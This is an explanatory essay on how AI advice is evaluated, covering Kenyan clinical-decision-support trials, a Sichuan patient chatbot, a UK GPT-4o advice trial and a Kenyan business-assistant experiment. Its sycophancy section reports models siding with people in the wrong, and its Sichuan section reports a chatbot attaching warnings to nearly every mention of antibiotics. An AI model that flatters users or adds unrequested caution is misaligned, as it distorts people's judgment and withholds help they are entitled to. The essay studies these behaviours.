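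The raters often disagreed. When two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement can't explain the improvement, because it tends to hide a real difference between two groups. A shared preference for detailed notes could explain some of the improvement. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues point out that a language model had already checked the notes that GPT-4.1 was grading.

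Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

### A trial with health as the main outcome

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded this trial, but OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool. Of 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

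The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, died, or suffered another safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

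Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). The table shows the adjusted odds ratios, which allow for differences between clinics and between officers:

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio, AI against no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
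| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Correct use of antibiotics in fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 70% of diagnoses without AI were appropriate, a ratio of 1.74 would mean 80% were appropriate with AI. Only the two ratios for ratings are clearly different from 1.

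### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

Without adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, slightly worse with AI. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 is better with AI. The two can point in opposite directions if one group has more patients at clinics where failure is common. In an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
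|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, mostly mild cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, sicker patients | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 98 of 3,500 (2.8%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most AI patients attend Clinic B.

Randomization is supposed to prevent this confounding, but only 103 officers were assigned at random, and a single busy officer can see hundreds of patients at one clinic. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with AI, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. In the earlier study, Penda split the officers within each clinic, which makes such imbalances less likely.

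The model also adjusts for officers. If a few busy officers with AI had unusually many failures, they would raise the raw rate a lot and the adjusted ratio much less. The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it depends on the model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. The model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one, so these 14 results are not independent of each other.

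News reports gave different figures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which is the adjusted ratio. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both reports are accurate, but the trial does not establish a decrease or an increase, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% rise.

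### Why the trial randomized officers

The trial could have switched the tool on for a random half of each officer's patients. This would have balanced the clinics and officers almost perfectly, but it would also have understated the tool's effect, because officers learn from the alerts. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. An officer who has learned from an alert to check a child's breathing will also check it in the next child, even with the tool off, so the patients without AI would benefit too.

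In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show that randomizing single decisions gives biased results when people change how they work as they get used to a tool. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with this problem.

Randomizing officers doesn't remove it entirely, because colleagues in the same clinic talk to each other. Earlier experience with the tool may matter more. The 2025 study ended on 18 April, and the trial began in the same clinics on 22 April. If the trial assigned officers afresh, roughly half of those without AI would have been using it until a few days before. Any habits they kept would make the two groups more alike. Wang and Baiocchi suggest a design in which officers start and stop using the tool at different, randomly chosen times, so that researchers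 can measure what officers retain after they stop.

### How many patients a rare outcome needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from advice that officers are free to ignore. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be worth having, and a standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group to detect it:

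n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting an effect that exists. With rates of 0.020 and 0.015:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The same formula gives 2,300 for a fall from 2% to 1%, so halving that difference requires more than four times as many patients.

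These figures assume that every patient was assigned independently. Patients of the same officer resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information. The required number increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how much more alike the outcomes of one officer's patients are than those of patients in general. The planners assumed 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.0056. Even a correlation that small raises the required number of patients from 10,800 to 16,200 per group, or 32,400 in total. The trial analysed 9,347 patients, so it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall of about that size, so even if that estimate is right, a trial like this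 would usually fail to detect the effect.

Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalization and death. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 people would be needed. Penda enrolled fewer than 10,000 in 12 weeks, so at that pace a trial of that size would take more than three years, and the model under test would be long out of date by the end.

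### Better care or better notes

The small sample is enough to explain why treatment failure showed no significant change. The ratings could still have overstated the improvement in care, because the panel judged care from notes, and the trial's software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into them. A plan that includes advice on warning signs looks better than one without it, even if the officer never gave the patient that advice. In Nigeria, too, doctors who read the file saw more improvement than physicians who had examined the patient.

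More specific measures in the Kenyan trial partly support this explanation. Patients with a fever received the correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean none, in 46% of cases without AI and 42% with it. New diagnoses of high blood pressure did not increase either. But the fever figures come from only 315 patients, too few to rule out a sizeable improvement. The tool also seems to have changed prescribing as well as the notes, since spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the AI cost $0.04.

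Researchers could test this by sending actors with scripted symptoms to both groups of officers. The actors would record what the officer asked, examined and prescribed, and physicians would rate the same visits from the notes alone. If the notes improved but the officers' behaviour didn't, the ratings would not be a valid measure of care.

### Two weeks may be too short

Many patients in primary care have colds and other illnesses that go away by themselves. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that even much better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Other benefits take longer to appear than the trial lasted. A clinical officer described one such case to Michigan Public, a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, she heard a murmur,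 and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have sent him home without the alert. If she had, and his cold had cleared up, a 14-day follow-up would probably have counted the visit as a success.

Poor care may also score better on this outcome. In a later analysis of the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines from officers went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. The two groups may have had different illnesses, but Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If an AI prevents an unnecessary prescription, the dissatisfied patient could therefore go back to a clinic, and a return visit with unresolved symptoms can count as treatment failure.

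A trial of the same tool with a year of follow-up would show whether the benefits come later. Researchers could also focus on patients with more to gain. Suppose one third of patients have a 4% risk of failure, the rest have a 1% risk, and the advice prevents a quarter of failures in the high-risk third only. Before the increase needed to account for clustering, a trial of all patients would need about 25,400 per group, and a trial of high-risk patients only about 5,300. Researchers should select these patients by their age and by the symptoms and temperature recorded on arrival. Selecting visits with a red alert would make the two groups no longer comparable, because officers who learn from the tool trigger fewer alerts.

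### Advice that officers left unused

Advice can't help a patient if the officer ignores it. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

An earlier version of the tool, which officers had to open themselves, had the same problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used it. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing. In 118 visits, the AI's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes. In 115 visits, it included a potentially harmful recommendation, which the officer followed at least partly in 67. The reviewers found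 no patient harmed as a result, but the net benefit is small when officers often don't follow good advice and sometimes follow bad advice.

Coaching may help officers make better use of the tool. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as the comparison group, for which the tool ran silently. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed near 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) partly attributes the early results to officers not knowing how important the red alerts were. But Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, so coaching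 may not explain all of the improvement. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool.

Comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with patients whose officers didn't would be misleading, because officers may follow it more readily when a patient is very ill. A better trial would randomly assign officers to no tool, the tool alone, or the tool with coaching. If patients did better only in the coaching group, the earlier result was probably due to officers not following the advice often enough. If coaching raised both adherence and the ratings but didn't improve patients' health in a large enough trial, there would again be reason to doubt the ratings.

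### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

The panel's ratings are process measures, which describe how officers gave care rather than what happened to patients. Health researchers often use a framework by the physician Avedis Donabedian, in which structures support processes and processes lead to outcomes. For example, a written rule on antibiotics is a structure, giving the antibiotic according to the rule is a process, and a wound without infection is an outcome. According to *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, good processes raise the chance of good outcomes where research has established the link. *Improvement Science in Anaesthesia* similarly describes process measures as showing whether staff correctly follow steps proven to benefit patients.

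With a proven step, a short calculation can replace years of waiting:

outcomes prevented = additional people who receive the treatment × their risk without it × share of that risk it removes

Suppose AI advice leads 100 more people with high blood pressure to take tablets for ten years. If each would otherwise have a 10% risk of a stroke in that time, and the tablets cut that risk by 30%, the advice prevents 100 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 strokes. A 14-day trial could not detect this effect, but a count of people taking the tablets would be good evidence of benefit. A count of prescriptions would be weaker evidence because some people never take the tablets.

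The rating "the treatment plan was appropriate" doesn't allow such a calculation, because it combines steps that save lives with others that make little difference, and nobody has measured how many treatment failures a better rating prevents. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the improvements in care may eventually benefit patients, but this assumes that better-rated care leads to better outcomes, which the trial could not show.

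Measuring a proven step of care can still mislead if the advice makes something else worse. In the 2025 study, the typical consultation took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. Officers who spend longer on each patient may see fewer, and ratings of single visits don't include patients who gave up waiting. In the trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare* recommends measuring both processes and outcomes. Process measures alone may lead a clinic to improve the wrong things, but the clinic still needs them to see what went wrong when outcomes are poor.

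### A chatbot that changed prescriptions in China

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice given to patients instead of clinicians. At a public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025, a random half of the people who booked an appointment online with participating physicians received a link to a medical chatbot, on average a day before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

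Only 17.1% of those who got the link used the chatbot, but the link still changed what physicians did. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the link affected only those who used it, its effect on their prescriptions was −4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ −27 points. Levitt used the same calculation for people who followed his coin.

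Chen and colleagues could randomize appointments because they could check whether physicians learned from the chatbot's users. They also randomly chose a third of the hospital's physicians to have no patients with the link. Patients without the link received similar care from both groups of physicians, so there was no sign that seeing chatbot users had changed physicians' general habits. Even among the participating physicians' online bookings, only about one visit in 12 involved a chatbot user.

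The changes matched the chatbot's advice. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI advice can change clinical decisions, even when the physician never sees the advice.

Whether the decisions improved depends on what the patients needed. Chinese hospitals have a record of overprescribing, and prescriptions of traditional medicines fell most among physicians who had prescribed them most often, which is consistent with a reduction in unnecessary treatment. But the chatbot attached warnings to almost every mention of antibiotics, and some patients need antibiotics. Chen and colleagues attribute its caution partly to developers' fear of legal liability. They sent the patients' opening messages to six other models,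 which recommended medicines without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions, a range too wide for medical evidence alone to explain.

The other results don't settle the question. People with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for similarities among patients of the same physician. They may have stayed away because they were better, or because they had less faith in the hospital. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of respondents with the link intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

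With the AI advice, 46 fewer visits per 1,000 ended with a prescription. Nobody can identify those 46 patients, because that would require knowing what each patient would have received without the advice. But a follow-up study could have independent physicians examine a random sample of patients from both groups on the day of the visit. The physicians could count how many patients in each group got a medicine they didn't need, and how many went without one they did need. If unneeded prescriptions fell by 40 per 1,000 visits and missed ones rose by 6, the advice would probably have done some good, unless one of those six patients had a serious infection.

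## Personal advice in Britain: whether people followed it, liked it and felt better

The patients in Sichuan still saw a physician after using the chatbot, so researchers could count prescriptions. People who ask an AI system about their sleep, their boss or a quarrel with a sister usually decide alone, and their decisions leave no medical record, so researchers have to ask them whether they followed the advice, whether they liked it and how they feel.

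### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July 2025. The institute recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt tired or were overdue for promotion. The institute then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups of about 256 people.

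Eight of the nine groups talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem for 20 minutes. Each of the eight had a different combination of three conditions: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the model received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before the talk and straight after it, and 95% came back to answer them again two to three weeks later.

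The trial randomly assigned people to talk about a problem or a hobby, and few dropped out, so it can show whether the two kinds of conversation have different effects. It can't show whether talking to an AI is better than asking a friend or doing nothing, because no group did either. If both kinds of conversation had helped equally, the groups would have had similar results.

A second AI model screened every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. Without the screen, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. This count excludes any harmful replies the screen missed.

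### What 75.6% adherence means

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Adherence was 77.7% when the model had the participant's details and 73.6% when it didn't. It was above 60% even for advice that an AI grader considered high-stakes, and Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't become more careful when more depends on the decision.

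These figures rest on what participants told the researchers, who had arranged the advice and were paying them. Some participants may have said yes to please the researchers, or misremembered. A yes could also refer to very different actions, since someone who tried a breathing exercise once and someone who resigned from their job could both say they followed the advice.

Even people who truthfully say they followed the advice might have done the same thing without it. Suppose GPT-4o tells 100 people to exercise more and 75 of them do. If 60 would have done so anyway, the advice changed what 15 people did, but adherence is still 75%. The hobby group can't be used to estimate that 60, because its members got different advice. A later trial could estimate it by having the AI write advice for some participants without showing it to them, then asking at the follow-up whether they had done what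 it recommended. Penda's study in Kenya did something similar with its comparison group, running the tool without showing its output.

### No lasting difference in well-being

The researchers used factor analysis to combine answers to 90 questions about mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single well-being score. This method gives more weight to questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a difference of 0.1 is about a tenth of the typical spread between people.

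Straight after the talk, the change in well-being since the start was 0.09 lower for people who had discussed a problem than for the hobby group. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Because the early result compares two groups, it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone felt worse than before. Luettgau and colleagues describe it in one place as personal advice lowering well-being and in another as the hobby talk briefly raising it.

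The later result is fairly precise, unlike the one on treatment failure in Kenya. The advice is unlikely to have had an average benefit much above 0.04 compared with a chat about hobbies, though some people may have gained more.

The control group also helps show whether the AI did harm. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety. People in the control group, who had talked about their hobbies, got worse just as often as the others. Without that comparison, the AI might have been blamed for the worse scores.

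Participants whose details GPT-4o had seen scored 0.05 standard deviations higher on well-being at the follow-up than those whose details it hadn't, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08. They still did no better than the hobby group. Higher adherence can hardly explain the gain. Personalisation raised adherence by 4.1 percentage points, so if it worked only by getting more people to follow the advice, following it would have to raise well-being by 0.05 ÷ 0.041 = 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect for one piece of advice. The conversation or the advice may have been better, or chance may have produced part of the result, since this was one of many comparisons.

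### Followers felt better, even when the advice was about a hobby

Maybe the advice helped those who followed it, and the others diluted the average. People who said they had followed it did improve more than people who said they hadn't:

| | Followers' lead straight after the talk | Followers' lead at the follow-up | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Hobby advice | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

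Straight after the talk, the people who would later follow the advice already felt better than those who wouldn't. Following the advice can't explain this early lead, because nobody had yet had time to act on it. The early lead accounts for nearly half of the lead at the follow-up for personal advice and about three quarters for hobby advice.

Followers of personal advice gained no more than followers of hobby advice, so the comparison provides no evidence that solving personal problems made people feel better. Hobby advice may itself have helped, since playing more music or going for more walks can cheer people up. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. People who tend to say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel better.

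An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the advice has no effect at all. Out of 200 participants, 100 are having a good month, and their well-being rises by 0.2 whatever they do. The other 100 stay the same. People having a good month have more energy, so 90 of them follow the advice, compared with 60 of the rest:

- The 150 followers gain 90 × 0.2 ÷ 150 = 0.12 on average.
- The 50 non-followers gain 10 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 on average.

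Followers seem to gain 0.08 from useless advice. Adherence in this example is 75%, about the same as in the trial.

To measure the effect of following, researchers could send a reminder to a random half of the participants and apply the calculation that Levitt used for his coin, but this needs a huge sample. If the reminder raised adherence by 10 percentage points and following raised well-being by 0.1, the two halves would differ by only 0.01. The trial's well-being scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 from one session to the next, so the variance of a change in score is at most about 2 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.22. The sample size formula for the Kenyan trial then gives:

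n = 7.84 × (0.22 + 0.22) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 34,500 people in each half

### One score for many different aims

The participants wanted to sleep better, get promoted, drink less or make peace with a parent. The study measured all of these aims with one score, the average of 90 answers. If advice on insomnia raised somebody's answers to four questions about sleep by one point each, that person might consider it a complete success, but their score would rise by only 4 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.04 points.

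Some good advice also makes people feel worse at first. Someone who opens the letters from the bank, stops drinking or has a lump examined may feel miserable for a fortnight. Other good advice mainly benefits someone else. A son who follows a sensible plan for looking after his father may be more tired than before, and the score counts only the son's well-being.

Longer follow-up would catch benefits that take time to appear, but people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later. The British trial kept 95% of its participants for two to three weeks. Even a randomized comparison can mislead if most participants drop out and the unhappy ones do so more often.

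The result also applies only to a single conversation that participants were paid to have. Regular use might do more, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of a chatbot built to improve college students' well-being. People who choose to talk to an AI may also benefit more than people assigned to do so by a researcher, as the title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) indicates.

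A better measure would let participants set their own goals. Before random assignment, researchers could ask everyone which problem they most wanted to solve and what would count as progress, then ask at the follow-up how far they had got. The control group could answer too, because its members had also picked a topic and thought about their problems before assignment. Some goals would be easier than others, but random assignment would spread easy and hard goals evenly across the groups. Two weeks would still be too short to measure slower changes, such as getting a promotion.

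### Flattering replies to people in a quarrel

Approval is the easiest measure of advice to collect, since an app can ask for a thumbs-up after every reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI model tells people in a conflict that they are right. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

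Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

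The table shows how much the flattering replies changed the answers, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

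In the three experiments, flattering replies reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, by 28%, 21% and 10%, and raised their ratings of the replies' quality by 9% to 15%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A developer who relied on user ratings would choose the flattering replies in all three experiments.

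In the second experiment, people also rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality when it was labelled as written by a human instead of an AI. But flattery changed their judgment of the dispute about equally under both labels, so a reply can sway people even when they distrust its source.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So the results don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The experiments also measured what people intended and wrote, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

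In the live conversations, nobody established who had been right in the conflict. The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* says the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Refusing to apologise to a friend who keeps borrowing money, for example, may be a good decision. The evidence that flattery made people's judgment worse comes mainly from the imagined disputes, where the standard was the opinion of Reddit readers.

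Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead to actions that didn't fit those values, such as having the AI script every message to a romantic partner. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

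Flattery may also raise adherence. In the British trial, a sycophancy score that combined several behaviours had no clear link with whether people followed the advice. But when the researchers analysed each behaviour separately, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and participants had helped to shape the conversations. If flattery does raise adherence, a model could score higher on that measure without giving better advice.

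Wanting to talk to an AI again is no better as evidence of good advice, because people seem to grow comfortable with whatever they have just tried. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 70.1% of people assigned to talk about their feelings with an AI for five minutes chose an AI for their next such conversation, a significantly higher share than among those assigned to a human.

### Teachers and coaches as judges

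Outside judges don't have the same reason to enjoy flattery, because the advice isn't about them. For *When AI Gives Advice*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 judges online, none of whom had asked for the advice. The judges worked as teachers, personnel staff, coaches, therapists or in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not technically be.

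The judges read posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, where people ask how to stop procrastinating or stick to a routine. For each of 50 posts, the researchers collected the most popular human reply, another highly ranked human reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each judge saw two posts, with four unlabelled replies to each, and typically took 21 minutes in total. Judges rated the replies on six qualities, such as clarity and likely effectiveness. They then ranked the replies twice, first by which was best overall and then by which would help most if the person followed it for several months.

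Both AI models clearly beat both human replies in the overall ranking, and their lead grew when the judges thought about the long run. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, but in the two rankings the difference between the models was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second study, 49 judges compared edited versions of the replies. The question they answered changed the winner:

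| Question | Ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Which reply is best overall? | Human reply, edited by AI |
| Which would help most in the long run? | GPT-4o's reply, edited by AI |

Length could have affected the results. The original human replies averaged 113 words and the AI-edited ones 317, although the AI had instructions to make only small changes. Human replies edited with guidance from the first study's judges averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. Readers may assume a longer reply is more careful, and longer replies also tend to score higher on HealthBench's checklists. The researchers didn't equalise the lengths, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

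The question about the long run is useful, but judges can only answer it with a forecast about someone they will never meet. Kumar and colleagues say that they measured perceived quality, not what people did or how they fared. A judge can see that a plan for getting up at six is clear and encouraging, but wouldn't know that the person who posted the question has a baby who wakes at four.

### What only the recipient knows

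A recipient can judge several parts of the advice better than any panel. Lena, the accountant with an offer from a start-up, knows whether she understood the explanation of the shares and whether the AI answered the question she meant to ask. She also knows what her partner will accept, how much she dreads another decade in the accounts department, and what she has already tried at the insurance company, such as asking for different work. Later, only she can say which parts of the advice she followed and why she ignored the rest.

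She is a poor judge of other things. If the AI gets her notice period wrong but sounds confident, she may give it full marks. She can't tell whether 60% is a reasonable estimate of the firm's chances, and she may not notice that the AI never mentioned her pension. In a quarrel, the person asking also knows only one side and usually tells it in their own favour.

A single rating mixes all of this together. An evaluator would learn more by asking Lena narrow questions, such as "Did the advice fit your circumstances?" and "Which part could you not carry out?", and having someone who has read her contract check the advice about her notice period. Her unfavourable answers are especially valuable, because flattery can make people like bad advice but wouldn't make them say that a plan was impossible to carry out.

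### When to ask about regret

Asking people to rate advice again later can correct some errors in an immediate rating. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Approval was lower in conversations where people had acted on the advice and voiced regret. By then they had learned how the message was received and noticed that it didn't sound like them.

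*RLHS* (2025) simulates what might happen after a user takes a model's advice and then collects a rating, to get hindsight ratings without waiting for real outcomes. Models trained on immediate ratings produced higher satisfaction at first, but models trained on the later ratings did better on hindsight ratings and on a measure of how much the user had actually gained. The method depends on realistic simulations, which are easier to write for advice about a purchase than for advice about a marriage.

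Regret has weaknesses as a measure too. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) asked people who had analysed data with the help of guidance how much they regretted relying on it. The median answer was 5.0 when the stated source was an AI and 2.0 when it was an expert or a group of analysts. So people may regret following the same advice more when they think it came from an AI. Regret also depends on luck, as the experiments on outcome bias showed. People who still believe a false claim an AI made have no reason to regret acting on it.

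A later question is therefore more informative when the result comes soon, the person can see it, and it depends more on the advice than on chance. Advice about a message to a sister meets these conditions within days, and advice about a diet does within a few months if the person has kept to it. Advice about Lena's job does not meet them. After a month she can say whether the work is as interesting as the AI predicted, but after 18 months the bankruptcy will affect everything she says about the advice.

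The wording of the follow-up question matters as much as its date. Asking "What have you learned since that the AI should have told you or asked you about?" produces specific answers that an evaluator can check, while "Do you regret following the advice?" encourages people to judge how lucky they were. If Lena replies that nobody mentioned the firm's debts, the evaluator can look up whether the accounts were public when she asked for advice. If she replies that the firm went bankrupt, the evaluator still has to find out whether anyone could have foreseen it.

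## Business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs: an average that hides gains and losses

Business advice shows results sooner than career advice because a small shop takes in money every week, and researchers can measure those results in shillings. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured the results of AI advice in a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The AI had no clear effect on average, but it caused owners who had been doing badly before the experiment to lose money, and those who had been doing well may have gained.

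### An assistant on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Some kept poultry, and others ran food stalls or internet cafés. After three baseline surveys, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get access to an assistant built on GPT-4 and sent the other 318 links to training guides from the International Labour Organization.

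The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them. The researchers warned the owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow.

The guides served as a placebo. Owners rarely read such material, and only one of the 640 mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. But offering something to both groups made it less likely that the AI group would report better figures just because somebody had tried to help. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, 38% of the comparison group used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment, so the results measure what this assistant added to whatever owners already used.

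Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times, asking for their revenue and profit in the last 7 and 30 days. They combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations, and capped extreme values. The owners reported these figures themselves. Gratitude might lead some owners to exaggerate their success, but it can't explain why others reported losses.

### Opposite effects in the two halves

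The estimates changed between drafts. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, contains the final estimates, and its appendix contains the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. "Low performers" are owners who scored below the median on the index before the experiment.

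| Group | Effect of access to the assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detectable | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | below 0.01 |
| High performers | Possibly over 15% better | 0.07 |
| Gap between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 |

The 2024 draft put the loss at about 8% and the gap at 0.27 standard deviations. In that draft, low performers lost 0.09 standard deviations and high performers gained 0.19. These effects cancel out in the average of 0.05 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16), which on its own could make the assistant seem harmless.

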